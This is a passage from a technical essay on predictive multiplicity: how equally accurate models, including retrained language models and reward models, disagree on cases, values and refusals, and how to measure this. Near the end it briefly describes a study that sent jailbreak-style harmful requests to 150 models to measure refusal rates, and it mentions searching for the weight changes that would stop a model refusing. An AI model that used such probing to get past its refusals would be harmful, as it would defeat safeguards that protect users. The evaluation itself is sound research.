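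Suppose each retrained model has a 5 per cent chance of differing from the baseline on any given question, independently of the other models and questions. The chance that all m retrained models match the baseline on a question is 0.95ᵐ, so the expected value of α is 1 − 0.95ᵐ. The table gives this value and the approximate expected D on a list of 500 questions.

| Retrained models | Expected α | Expected D |
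|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 6% |
| 10 | 40% | 7% |
| 20 | 64% | 7% |
| 50 | 92% | 7% |
| 100 | 99% | 8% |

Each retrained model is expected to differ from the baseline on 5 per cent of questions. Two retrained models are expected to differ from each other on 9.5 per cent (2 × 0.05 × 0.95), because they disagree whenever exactly one of them departs from the baseline. Neither figure changes as the collection grows. Discrepancy (D) can't fall as models are added, but it rises slowly, because it is the disagreement rate of whichever model happened to depart from the baseline most often.

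A company could therefore report that "92 per cent of answers depend on the training run" or that "a rerun changes 5 per cent of answers", and both would be true of the same 50 models. Reports of α from retrained models should include the number of models, and α values are comparable only between collections of the same size.

Real models tend to disagree about the same cases, so their disagreements are not independent. The 2026 recidivism study that extended self-consistency covers RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. Its two researchers trained 78 scoring models with similar accuracy and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. Two models picked at random disagreed on about 9 per cent of people, and the whole pool was split over about 30 per cent. If pairs had disagreed at the same rate but each model had departed from a common answer independently, the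 pool would have been split over about 98 per cent. The disputed cases were mostly close to the line between a high-risk and a low-risk prediction, which fits what Watson-Daniels and colleagues found near 50 per cent.

A large collection of models can still be too uniform to show how much acceptable models disagree. Marx and colleagues fitted 1,100 classifiers to the COMPAS data with an ordinary statistics package, varying only the penalties that discourage large weights. Among those within the tolerance, they found an α of 10 per cent and a D of 7 per cent, whereas their exact search had found 44 and 17 per cent. A collection of trained models can show that predictions conflict, but Marx and colleagues warn against using one to certify that they do not. The RisCanvi researchers similarly note that the high agreement in their pool reflects their training procedure, and that they would need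 a separate search for each inmate to find out whether some acceptable model could reverse that inmate's prediction.

That may be one reason they found much less conflict than Marx and colleagues did. They suggest another reason may be that they admitted only models that met extra conditions. Each model had to have similar error rates across groups defined by age, sex and nationality, and its score could not rise when an inmate made progress in rehabilitation. These conditions shrink the set, and the remaining models may make more similar predictions even when, as here, their weights vary widely.

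### What auditors do with contested cases

*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* recommends giving each inmate the lowest risk score that any model in the pool produces. If the models only classify inmates as high-risk or not, an inmate counts as high-risk only if every model agrees. The recommendation is based on the legal principle that doubt should favour the accused. Inmates usually cannot see how the tool arrived at a score, so they have little chance of showing that an equally good model would have given them a lower one. The rule gives them the lower score without their having to appeal.

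Compared with a typical single model of the same type, the rule cut the share of non-reoffenders wrongly labelled as likely reoffenders from 43.0 to 27.8 per cent. It also raised the share of actual reoffenders that the models missed from 17.0 to 31.1 per cent, though RisCanvi itself missed 84.3 per cent. Overall accuracy rose from 64.6 to 71.2 per cent, but mostly because 71 per cent of the people in the test did not reoffend, so a more lenient rule is right more often. Balanced accuracy, which gives reoffenders and non-reoffenders equal weight, rose only from 70.0 to 70.6 per cent. The researchers acknowledge the drawback for public safety and recommend the rule for punitive decisions, where overestimating risk harms the inmate.

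Like α, the rule also depends on the number of models. Each model added to the pool can lower an inmate's score but never raise it, so a prison service that trained 500 models would be more lenient than one that trained 78, even if both intended the same policy. An authority that adopts the rule should decide in advance how many models to include and how to build the pool.

Sending contested cases to a person is the other main option. Watson-Daniels and colleagues point out that if a developer withheld every contested prediction, α would be the share of cases withheld. By the arithmetic above, that could soon be most of them. Banerjee and colleagues use a measure that depends less on the number of models. For each case, they take the distance of the models' average probability from 50 per cent and subtract the average amount by which the models' probabilities change when the input is altered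 slightly. Cases with low scores go to a human reviewer.

They tested this on their fine-tuned language models, so the results are not direct evidence about recidivism. In recognising paraphrases, about 7 per cent of all test cases were mistakes that escaped review with a score from one model, and almost none were with a score from 100. Most of the improvement came between three and ten models, which is encouraging for anyone who can't train 100. Their method still cannot catch every mistake, because models can all agree on a wrong answer. It also assumes that the reviewer knows the right answer.

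## Applying the measures to questions without correct answers

The formulas for α and D compare two models' answers with each other and don't use a correct answer, so a developer can calculate both on value questions. But accuracy doesn't limit disagreement on those questions. The bound that Marx and colleagues proved for D holds because two accurate models both mostly match the labels (the recorded correct answers), and so mostly match each other. When a question has no label, neither model can be marked wrong, so their accuracy on other questions doesn't show whether they agree on this one.

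Suppose a baseline and a rival each solve 95 per cent of a set of maths problems, so their answers can differ on at most 10 per cent of them. The developer then asks both models 500 value questions with two options each, and the rival picks the opposite option from the baseline every time. On these questions, α and D are both 100 per cent. The rival still belongs to the Rashomon set, even at a tolerance of zero, because its maths score equals the baseline's.

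The bound would hold again if both models were scored against some other list of answers in place of correct ones, such as a company's written policy. If the policy gives an answer to each of the 500 questions, and each model follows it on 90 per cent of them, the models can disagree on at most 20 per cent. But a company that admits models to the set by how well they follow the policy has turned its value questions into scored ones, which brings back the circularity problem.

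Two runs of the same training recipe may pick up the same leanings from the same text, so the models won't necessarily disagree a lot, even without a limit on how much they can disagree.

### How far identical training holds models together

D'Amour and colleagues measured this for images. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed. The copies scored about 75.9 per cent on ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. The researchers also fine-tuned a larger pre-trained network, BiT, 30 times, varying the seed and the method of setting the starting weights. They tested both groups on ObjectNet, which shows some of the same kinds of object in unfamiliar settings. In the table, the limit is twice the average error, the most that pairs of these models could disagree on average.

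| Network and test | Average error | Limit on disagreement | Measured disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT, ImageNet | 13.8% | 27.6% | 6.4% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 24.1% | 48.2% | 16.0% |
| BiT, ObjectNet | 48.0% | 96.0% | 25.3% |
| ResNet-50, ObjectNet | 74.1% | none | 50.9% |

Disagreement rises with error, as expected from the bound. The ResNet-50 copies already disagreed on 24.5 per cent of the ImageNet photographs of the 113 kinds of object in ObjectNet, so some of the rise comes from the choice of objects.

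The last row is the most useful one for value questions. Accuracy sets no limit on disagreement there, yet two copies gave the same answer 49 per cent of the time. They can't both have been right on more than about 26 per cent of the photographs, so they made the same mistake on at least 23 per cent, presumably because they shared training photographs and a network design. Any agreement between retrained language models on value questions must come from the same kind of source.

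The group's experiments on BERT, an early language model from Google, come closer to values. They pre-trained it five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times on each task, changing only seeds. On one task, working out who a pronoun refers to, accuracy ranged only from 96.0 to 96.5 per cent. To check whether the models relied on stereotypes, the researchers measured how closely each model's tendency to link "she" or "he" to a profession correlated with the share of women in that profession in the United States. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier research had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 across different types of model, so changing the seed mattered about as much as changing the type of model. On a second task, scoring how similar two sentences are, the correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

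A model's accuracy barely predicted how much it relied on stereotypes (rank correlations of 0.08 and 0.21), so a developer could not count on a narrower accuracy tolerance to make the models match on stereotypes. Models from the same pre-training run tended to resemble one another, especially on pronouns, so fine-tuning had not erased the differences between pre-training runs.

D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress-test result describes one trained model, not its architecture or training method. Some of their experiments isolated the seed less cleanly than these. They also varied the type of network when predicting kidney injury from hospital records, and they varied the input variables for a genetic risk score.

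### Reward models

Developers rely on unlabelled judgements when they train chatbots. In a common form of post-training, they train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer. The reward model then scores new answers while the language model learns to write answers that score well. The original comparisons are labelled with the answers people picked, but the new answers have no labels.

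Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues studied this in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) with T5, another family of Google models. They pre-trained T5 five times at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion weights, then fine-tuned each pre-trained model five times for each of three tasks, which produced 25 reward models per size for each task. The pre-training seed also determined which part of a large text collection the model trained on, so these runs differed slightly more than runs trained on the same text in a different order.

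The 25 models performed about equally well on comparisons like those in the training data. The largest ones matched the human choice between two summaries 71.4 per cent of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The researchers then had a language model write several summaries of the same post, and each reward model picked the summary it scored highest. The table shows how often two of the largest reward models picked the same one.

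| Summaries to choose from | Same pre-training run | Different pre-training runs | Picking at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85.9% | 78.1% | 50% |
| 4 | 74.3% | 61.8% | 25% |
| 16 | 56.7% | 40.0% | 6% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 26.2% | 2% |

Agreement falls as the list grows, partly because a longer list offers more ways to differ. But in every row, reward models agreed less often when they came from different pre-training runs. Larger models did not agree more often across pre-training runs. With 16 summaries, agreement was 44.7 per cent at the smallest size, 39.4 per cent at the middle size and 40.0 per cent at the largest.

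These figures make the disagreement look more serious than it is, because two reward models may pick different summaries that both models score highly. A random summary scored 0.67 on average. The best of 64 scored 2.88 under the model that chose it and 2.35 under models from other pre-training runs, so about three-quarters of the improvement remained under the other models.

As reinforcement learning trained the language model to score well on one reward model, the reward models increasingly disagreed about how to rank its answers. The disagreement grew more between reward models from different pre-training runs. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that the final language model is closely fitted to the particular reward model used to train it. A developer that retrains its reward model for a successor, even on the same human comparisons, could therefore change the successor's leanings unintentionally.

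The reward models also shared some faults. When the researchers trained assistants to be helpful, about half of the answers were lists with three of the five reward models, and also with the average of all five. Lists made up only about 8 per cent of the answers in the human comparisons. Retraining would not have revealed this fault as a disagreement between the models, because they all rewarded lists.

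In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) studied ten reward models built on Google's Gemma 2B. The ten gave quite different scores to the same answer, with a median variance above 3 on each of four benchmarks. The paper describes them as independently trained, but its appendix shows that the researchers trained one full model, added nine more output layers, and froze everything underneath. The ten models therefore differ only in how they convert one shared internal representation into a score, so the experiment can't show what a new pre-training run would change.

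Raw scores are also hard to compare between models. A reward model learns only from the difference between two answers' scores, so adding 5 to both doesn't affect its training. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan allowed for this by measuring the gap between the preferred and rejected answers' scores, which also varied a good deal between models. But models with gaps of 2 and 6 still prefer the same answer. Counting how often models pick the same answer, as in the 2023 experiment, is a better way to compare what they favour.

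### Rates in place of labels

On a value question, the natural replacement for a predicted label is the chance that a model gives each answer. A developer can estimate it by asking the question many times. For a question with two options, let p_h(x) be the chance that model h picks option A on question x. The formulas with a threshold δ, which Watson-Daniels and colleagues wrote for risk estimates, then work without any change except that p_h(x) replaces the risk. For questions with more than two options, one reasonable choice is the total variation distance:

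TV(x) = ½ Σₐ |p_h(a | x) − p_h₀(a | x)|

This adds up the differences between two models' chances of giving each answer a, then halves the total so that it runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the baseline recommends the library 60 per cent of the time, the sports ground 30 per cent and neither 10 per cent, while another model recommends them 40, 40 and 20 per cent of the time. The differences are 20, 10 and 10 points, so the distance is 0.2. With only two options, the distance is the difference between the two models' chances of recommending either one.

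The example below uses invented figures for three models and four questions. Each entry is the chance of choosing option A.

| Question | Baseline | Second model | Third model | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60–0.92 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.45–0.58 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.40–0.55 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.08–0.12 |

One way to compare the models is by majority answer, the option a model picks more than half the time. The baseline's majority answers are A, A, B and B. The second model differs on question 2 and the third on question 3. On two of the four questions, at least one model contradicts the baseline, so α is 50 per cent. Each model contradicts it on only one question, so D is 25 per cent.

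With a threshold of 0.2 instead, only question 1 counts as a conflict. The third model's chance on that question is 0.32 below the baseline's, and no other difference exceeds 0.15. α and D are therefore both 25 per cent.

The majority method misses the largest change in the table. On question 1, the share of users who would get option B rises from 8 in 100 with the baseline to 40 in 100 with the third model, but both models have the same majority answer. The method also overstates the change on question 2, where the second model moved by only 10 points but crossed the 50 per cent line. The threshold method misses questions 2 and 3, although the usual answer changed on both, and the 15-point move on question 3 may matter to users. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 adds both questions and gives an α of 75 per cent and a D of 50 per cent. The viable prediction range in the last column, taken from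 the earlier work on risk estimates, needs no threshold. It shows that only question 4 has much the same answer whichever model the developer picks.

Asking each model each question once and counting the changed answers would be worse than either method. If two models pick A with chances p and q, their single answers differ with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Averaged over the four questions, the baseline's answer would differ from the second model's 34 per cent of the time and from the third's 40 per cent of the time. But the baseline would also differ from itself 33 per cent of the time if asked twice, so nearly all of the apparent change is the model's ordinary randomness.

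Repeating each question reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If the baseline's true chance of picking A on question 2 is 0.55, then in 20 attempts it will pick B more often than A about one time in four. The developer would then record a changed majority answer even though the chance of picking A was the same.

### Stances by topic

Models mostly answer value questions in prose, without picking from a list. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) turned such answers into numbers by classifying their stance. It used 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, from a collection of prompts by people in 75 countries. Each model answered every question five times. OpenAI's GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. For each topic, the researchers averaged these probabilities over all five answers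 to all 50 questions. They treat the resulting three numbers, which add up to 1 and are together called v(T), as the model's value on topic T.

They measured change with what they call drift magnitude. For a stance s and two versions of a model, t and t′, it is

M_s(t, t′) = v_t′(T)_s − v_t(T)_s

which is the later share of that stance minus the earlier share. In one experiment they fine-tuned the same small Llama 3 model on two different datasets. On immigration, training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised the neutral share by 0.38. Training on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks, raised it by 0.01 and raised the supportive share by 0.15. The researchers suggest that the WildChat answers were often neutral because they came from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides. A new set of example conversations can therefore alter a successor's stances even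 if nobody chose it for that reason.

Bhatia and colleagues compared stages within a single training run, but the formula works equally well with the predecessor as t and the successor as t′. Their other measure, drift time, is the fraction of training steps that a stance takes to get close to its highest or lowest level, so it has no meaning if the developer trained the successor from scratch.

Opposite changes cancel in a topic average, which is its main weakness. If a successor becomes more supportive on 25 questions about immigration and equally less supportive on the other 25, the drift is zero. A developer can avoid this by calculating the distance for each question before averaging, but will need more than five answers per question. The standard error of a rate can be as high as 22 percentage points with five answers, compared with at most about 3 for the 250 answers on a whole topic.

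The classifier adds its own errors. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4o's labels on 92 per cent. If GPT-4o misclassifies both models' answers in the same way, most of the error cancels when the developer subtracts one share from the other. The error won't cancel if the successor writes in a new style that GPT-4o classifies differently. The three categories are also coarse, since a refusal and a balanced essay could both count as neutral.

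### Rankings of values

A stance covers one topic, but many decisions involve a conflict between two things the model favours. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues published 43,960 questions that each set one value against another, covering 3,302 values in all. A post by a researcher named Tim on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, uses these questions to rank the values of several models. In one example, a volunteer asks how police recover deleted files in a child abuse case, which sets "legal justice" against "experience sharing". Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to give technical details. An automated grader gave the reply 2 out of 6 for legal justice and 0 out of 6 for experience sharing, so the reply favoured legal justice slightly.

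The ranking comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning pairwise contests into a scale. It gives each value a strength θ, and the chance that value A beats value B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

Equal strengths give each side a 50 per cent chance of winning. Tim added a term for questions whose wording favours one side. Without that term, Grok-4's strengths of 3.69 for "dramatic craft" and −3.41 for "narrative restraint" imply that dramatic craft would win 99.9 per cent of the time. GPT-4.1-mini's strengths of 1.71 and −0.02 imply 85 per cent. Both models prefer dramatic craft, but Grok-4's preference is much stronger.

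To test the rankings, Tim fitted them to 90 per cent of the questions and predicted the winners in the other 10 per cent, repeating this with 50 random splits. Guessing would be right half the time. The rankings were right 88.1 per cent of the time for Grok-4 and 85.6 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 63.9 per cent for GPT-4o, 62.6 per cent for o3 and 62.4 per cent for o4-mini. At around 62 per cent, a ranking describes the model's behaviour poorly, and a difference between two such rankings could easily be noise. The data are also limited, because each value appears in fewer than 27 questions on average.

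Tim also used Petri, an Anthropic tool in which one AI system questions another, to run longer conversations on 20 pairs of values. The rankings predicted better than chance which of two values a given model would favour. Comparing a model with its successor, though, requires predicting which of two models favours a value more strongly, and the rankings did this for some pairs of models but not others. The test was fairly easy, because the rankings predicted large differences on all 20 pairs. Tim calls the work an interim note and says the method assumes that preferences are transitive (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C) and don't depend on context. Both assumptions may be false for a language model. If a successor's preferences depend on context in a new way, its ranking could stay much the same while its behaviour changes.

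### Correcting for the noise of sampled answers

Researchers often measure how alike two models are by correlating their rates across questions. In the four-question example, the baseline's rates have a correlation of 0.99 with the second model's and 0.81 with the third's. These figures use the true rates, but a developer has only estimates from a limited number of answers. Noise in the estimates lowers the correlation, so two models look less alike than they are.

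The psychologist Charles Spearman published a correction for this in 1904:

r_true ≈ r_observed / √(R_A × R_B)

R_A and R_B are the reliabilities of the two sets of measurements, meaning how well each model's rates agree with its own rates on a second attempt. The developer can ask each model every question 40 times and split the answers into two batches of 20. R_A is the correlation between model A's two batches, and R_B is the same correlation for model B. The observed correlation is then the one between a batch from A and a batch from B.

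If the reliabilities are 0.80 and 0.90 and the observed correlation is 0.72, the corrected figure is 0.72 / √0.72, or about 0.85. With that much noise, even two models with perfectly correlated true rates would show only about 0.85, so 0.72 is closer to full agreement than it looks. (This correction is separate from Spearman's rank correlation, which D'Amour and colleagues and Eisenstein and colleagues used.)

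The estimate becomes unstable when the reliabilities are low, and it can exceed 1. It removes only the noise that differs between batches, so it does not correct for a classifier that consistently mislabels the same kind of answer. A correlation is also unaffected by a shift that is equal across all questions. If a successor refuses 10 percentage points more often than its predecessor on every question, their refusal rates have a correlation of 1, so the developer also needs to report the difference in average rates.

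## How the set is searched or sampled in practice

To calculate α or D, a developer first needs the competing models. It can search a whole class of models for the ones that contradict the baseline most, or it can sample, which usually means training models in the ordinary way and keeping those within the tolerance. Search finds the most extreme disagreement, but it is exact only for simple kinds of model. Sampling works for any model that a developer has the resources to train more than once, and it shows the disagreement that training tends to produce.

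### Exact search for linear classifiers

Marx and colleagues searched the linear classifiers with integer programming, a method for problems in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. The unknowns are the classifier's weights and, for each person, a variable that equals 1 if the classifier agrees with the baseline about that person and 0 if it does not. To find D, the program makes the number of agreements as small as the tolerance allows:

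minimise Σᵢ 1[h(xᵢ) = h₀(xᵢ)] subject to M(h) ≤ M(h₀) + ε

The developer gives the training data, the baseline and the tolerance to a program called a solver, which returns the eligible classifier that disagrees with the baseline most often. The solver divides the possible classifiers into groups and discards any group that it can prove contains nothing better than the best classifier found so far. When no groups remain, the best classifier found is the exact answer.

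For α, the program forces the classifier to contradict the baseline about one person and makes the error as small as possible:

minimise M(h) subject to h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)

The result is the smallest loss of accuracy needed to reverse that person's prediction. If the error has to rise from 32.7 to 33.1 per cent, the person counts towards α at a tolerance of 1 percentage point but not at 0.3. Solving the problem once per person therefore gives α at every tolerance.

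That still means about 4,300 problems for the smallest dataset and over 90,000 for the largest. Marx and colleagues saved time by reusing classifiers. A classifier that reverses one person's prediction often reverses other people's too, so the search for the next person starts from the best suitable classifier already found. They allowed six hours per dataset for all the α problems, or about a quarter of a second per person on the largest dataset.

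A solver that runs out of time still gives upper and lower limits on D and α. Suppose it has found an eligible classifier that agrees with the baseline on 850 of 1,000 people, and has proved that no eligible classifier agrees on fewer than 800. D is then between 15 and 20 per cent. A person counts towards the upper limit on α but not the lower one if the solver has neither found an eligible classifier that reverses their prediction nor proved that none exists.

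The answer is exact only for linear classifiers. A decision tree with the same error might reverse predictions that no equally accurate linear classifier can. Nobody can run this kind of search over the billions of weights in a language model.

### Listing every decision tree

A sparse decision tree asks only a few yes–no questions before it gives an answer. If the data consist of yes–no facts, there are finitely many such trees, and TreeFarms, a program by Xin and colleagues, can list every one within the tolerance. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) used it in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* to check how much a sample misses, which matters because few companies could list every model. They argue that the European Union's AI Act expects companies to report how well high-risk systems perform for specific people, and that disagreement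 among equally good models is one way to measure this.

On the COMPAS data, TreeFarms listed over two million trees, with an α of 52 per cent. Frohnapfel and colleagues then trained trees by ordinary means, varying the settings, the seed and the training data, and 500 of these gave an α of 48 per cent. The α from Marx and colleagues' fitted classifiers fell much further short of the value from exact search. The two studies used different kinds of model, but a likely reason for the larger gap is that Marx and colleagues varied only one kind of setting.

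Frohnapfel and colleagues found further support for this explanation using artificial data in which half the cases had random labels, so that good models should split evenly on them. They trained 10,000 trees on the same 8,000 examples, and the trees mostly behaved alike even on the random cases. They then trained only 200 trees, each on 800 examples drawn at random from the same 8,000, with repeats allowed. These trees showed far more of the disagreement, nearly as much as 10,000 trees each trained on a completely new dataset. Data from a large American survey gave a similar result.

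The benefit of varying the data would probably be smaller elsewhere. Both experiments used a tolerance of ten percentage points, which lets in much weaker models than Marx and colleagues' one point did, and decision trees are unusually sensitive to their data, as Breiman found. But adding models that differ in only one respect still seems to reveal little about what the other choices would have changed.

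Sampled and listed trees also represent different things. Frohnapfel and colleagues calculated each person's conflict ratio, the share of models giving the minority prediction, which ranges from 0 to 0.5. The number of people whose ratio exceeded a threshold was sometimes higher in the sample than in the full list and sometimes lower. They point out that the full list gives every tree equal weight, including trees that ordinary training would hardly ever produce.

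### Neural networks

With neural networks, researchers either retrain a network or alter one that they have already trained.

Retraining requires a recipe and a computing budget, and it produces models that a company could have shipped. Apicella and colleagues tested which source of randomness matters most by changing the starting weights, the order of the data, and dropout (which switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step) one at a time. On three sets of tabular data, changing all three sources at once gave about as much disagreement as changing the starting weights alone. On two sets of pictures, the sources differed much less in their effects. The researchers used different network designs for tables and pictures, so they can't say whether the data or the design caused the contrast. A developer who doesn't know which source matters for its own model should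 vary all of them.

Weight perturbation, which Hsu and Calmon proposed in 2022, starts from one trained network and adjusts its weights to push the prediction for a chosen case as far as possible while keeping the network's loss within the tolerance. It is the closest equivalent of exact search for a neural network because it searches directly for disagreement. But it can't rule out a larger disagreement, and it has to be repeated for each case.

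The method that takes the least computation is to use dropout when the network makes predictions instead of when it trains, so that each random pattern of switched-off units counts as a separate model. Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, drew 5,000 models this way at each of ten dropout rates from 1 to 10 per cent. They were studying copies that attackers make of other people's models, so they judged quality by how often a copy agreed with the original. For income prediction with dropout rates of up to 3 per cent, α ranged from 20 to 74 per cent and D from 8 to 10 per cent. For predicting whether people had moved home in the past year, α ranged from 40 to 100 per cent although D was close to zero. Such a gap is unsurprising with 5,000 models, because α rises as models are added.

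All 5,000 models come from one trained network, so they can't show what a second training run would have learned. The method also works poorly for some language models. Chang and colleagues, for instance, trained theirs without dropout, so switching units off may simply make performance worse.

### Why a value comparison needs sampling

A successor comes from training, not from a search for the model that disagrees most with its predecessor, so the useful comparison is with other trained models. Such a search would only confirm that some equally capable model answers value questions differently, which is almost certainly true of any large language model. Search is more useful for other questions, such as how small a change to the weights would make a model stop refusing dangerous requests.

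Every sampled model within the tolerance belongs to the full set, so a sample's α and D are lower bounds on those of the set. Missing the other models matters less when comparing a model's values with its successor's, because a model that training would almost never produce isn't a fair standard for a successor. It matters more to an inmate or a borrower, who may have good reason to care about a rare model that would have treated them better.

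This lower bound holds only if the developer knows each model's answers exactly. With a language model, the developer has to estimate them, and the errors can push α up. For example, on the question where the baseline picks option A 55 per cent of the time, 20 attempts give the wrong majority answer about one time in four. If ten identical copies of the baseline were tested this way, there is a 94 per cent chance that at least one would appear to contradict it. A developer should therefore measure the baseline ten more times, as if each time were a new model, to see how much α noise alone produces.

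### How many models are enough

The number of models needed to estimate α depends on how often each answer changes. The table shows how many reruns a developer needs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one different answer to a question, assuming that the runs are independent and the answers are exact.

| Share of reruns that would answer differently | Reruns needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
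| 30% | 9 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

A few reruns will find most of the questions on which training runs are evenly split, but not those on which only a rare run differs. This probably explains why the results from 500 trees were so close to those from two million. So five matching reruns don't prove that a question is settled, because if 45 per cent of runs would answer differently from the baseline, all five would still match it about one time in 20.

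A developer with few reruns can count only the questions with a high conflict ratio. This figure has no built-in tendency to rise as the developer adds models, and in Frohnapfel and colleagues' survey data it settled down early. Average pairwise disagreement is another good choice, for the same reason. (A significance test has its own minimum number of models.)

Apicella and colleagues chose pools of 100 networks after checking how precisely they could estimate the share of networks that fell within the tolerance. The typical standard error of that share was about 10 percentage points with ten networks and about 3 with 100. They did not run the same check on α, and they warn that 100 may not be enough for other measures.

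### What to rerun for a language model

The cheapest way to retrain a language model is to repeat only the post-training, with new seeds, from the same base model. The copies then share everything learned in pre-training. Chang and colleagues cite earlier work on BERT in which a new pre-training seed added less disagreement on ordinary tasks than a new fine-tuning seed did. But measures of bias did shift with the pre-training seed, and in Chang and colleagues' own models, a new pre-training run changed refusals far more than new post-training did. Repeating only the post-training may therefore give a fair idea of the variation in benchmark scores but understate the variation in values.

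Repeating the pre-training as well covers both stages but takes much more computing. According to Chang and colleagues, Madaan and colleagues (2025) pre-trained ten 7-billion-weight models, changing only the starting weights, and each run took about 15,000 processor-hours on Nvidia A100s. All ten runs would take a thousand of these processors about six days. Chang and colleagues used smaller models partly for this reason. They also avoided most of the pre-training by starting from models released by another project, DataDecide, which had trained three models per data recipe.

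Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) propose a substitute in *Signal and Noise* that uses checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers regularly save during training. A model's benchmark scores go up and down from one checkpoint to the next. The group trained 20 models with about 1 billion weights each, ten with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. This took 23,000 processor-hours, or about 1,150 per model. They then compared how much each benchmark's score varied between runs with how much it varied over the last checkpoints of a run.

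Benchmarks that varied more between runs also varied more between checkpoints. Variation between checkpoints accounted for 82 per cent of the differences among benchmarks in how much starting weights affected the score, and 86 per cent of the differences in how much data order affected it. In a separate check on a larger model, five checkpoints gave a rough estimate of a benchmark's variation, but most benchmarks needed about 20 for an estimate reliably within 20 per cent of the true figure. The checkpoints already exist, so only testing them takes extra computation, though it can take a lot. Heineman and colleagues used 94,000 processor-hours for testing, about four times as many as for training the 20 models, although they also tested hundreds of other models.

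The method is seriously limited for comparing values because it shows how much a total score moves but not which answers change. Two checkpoints with the same score can disagree on many questions, like the bank's two equally accurate models. The benchmarks covered knowledge, mathematics and code, and the models had no post-training, so they were not yet assistants that refuse or disclose things. The strong relationship shows that the two kinds of variation rise together, not that they are equally large.

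### A frontier model trained only once

A frontier model costs far more to train than a model with 7 billion weights, so its developer will often have only one pre-training run. The developer can still search or sample the set in several ways, although no published study appears to have tested them on a frontier model's values.

The developer can repeat the post-training several times from the same base model, or apply the same post-training to each of the last few checkpoints. It can also go back to a checkpoint from shortly before the end of pre-training and finish the run again with the remaining text in a different order. Each branch that repeats the last 1 per cent of the text adds about 1 per cent to the cost of pre-training. Chang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Lu and colleagues in which branches that differed only in that last 1 per cent refused differently after identical post-training,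 so even a late branch can change relevant behaviour.

All these copies share most of their training history, so they will probably differ less than complete reruns would. If a successor differs from its predecessor no more than the copies differ from one another, the developer can reasonably call the change ordinary, because complete reruns would presumably have differed at least as much. This assumes the developer has allowed for the noise of sampled answers, which would otherwise make the copies look too different. If the successor differs more than the copies do, the developer can't tell whether the new recipe caused the change or whether a complete rerun would have differed just as much.

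To narrow this down, the developer could train small models by the same recipe and measure the difference that the copies leave out. Suppose that, with small models, repeating the post-training changes 4 per cent of answers to value questions and repeating everything changes 12 per cent, three times as many. If repeating the frontier model's post-training changes 3 per cent of answers, a complete rerun might change about 9 per cent. A successor that changes 7 per cent would then look ordinary, while one that changes 20 per cent would not. (These figures are invented.)

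The estimate depends on the ratio staying the same as models grow. Chang and colleagues found that pre-training had a much larger effect on refusals than post-training seeds at all three sizes they tried, from 150 million to 1 billion weights. Frontier models are much larger, and their post-training is usually longer and more elaborate, so a developer should try at least two or three sizes and check whether the ratio changes before relying on it.

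## How much retrained language models differ in refusals, honesty and opinions

Several research groups have retrained language models and measured whether the new versions refuse the same requests, admit failure as often, or take the same side on political questions. None compared a deployed model with its successor, but their results give a developer some idea of how much ordinary reruns differ.

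### Which requests a model refuses

Chang and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments. Each of their 150 models had about 1 billion weights and was pre-trained on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). All 150 then went through the same post-training, which included examples of refusing harmful requests. The researchers sent every model 3,212 harmful requests, worded to get past its refusals, and collected 20 responses to each. A classifier called WildGuard marked each response as a refusal or not, which gave every model a refusal rate for each request. The researchers then correlated these rates between models, using Spearman's correction for sampling noise.

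| What two models have in common | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pre-training run | 0.984 |
| The same data recipe and pre-training seed, but separate runs | 0.844 |
| The same data recipe, but different pre-training seeds | 0.811 |
| Nothing but the post-training recipe | 0.779 |

A model's refusal rates predict about 97 per cent of the variation (the squared correlation) in the refusal rates of another model from the same pre-training run. The figure falls to about 66 per cent for a model from a new run on the same data, and to 61 per cent for one from a run on different data. The order was the same in all 25 data recipes. These figures suggest that when a developer changes the pre-training data and the successor refuses different requests, most of the difference would have appeared in a new run on the same data.

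The figure of 0.844 comes from one data recipe, for which runs with different seeds had a correlation of 0.814. Chang and colleagues also found that sharing only the starting weights or only the data order between runs did not measurably raise the correlation. Two models refuse the same requests because they come from the same run, and sharing a seed has much less effect.

Single requests show how answers change more clearly than correlations do. Of the requests that one model fails to refuse at least nine times in ten, another model from the same run also fails to refuse 75 per cent at that rate. The figure is 61 per cent for a model from a new run on the same data and 59 per cent for a model trained on different data. Even within the same run, a quarter of these requests fall below the nine-in-ten threshold, partly because sampling noise can move a rate from, say, 18 in 20 to 17 in 20.

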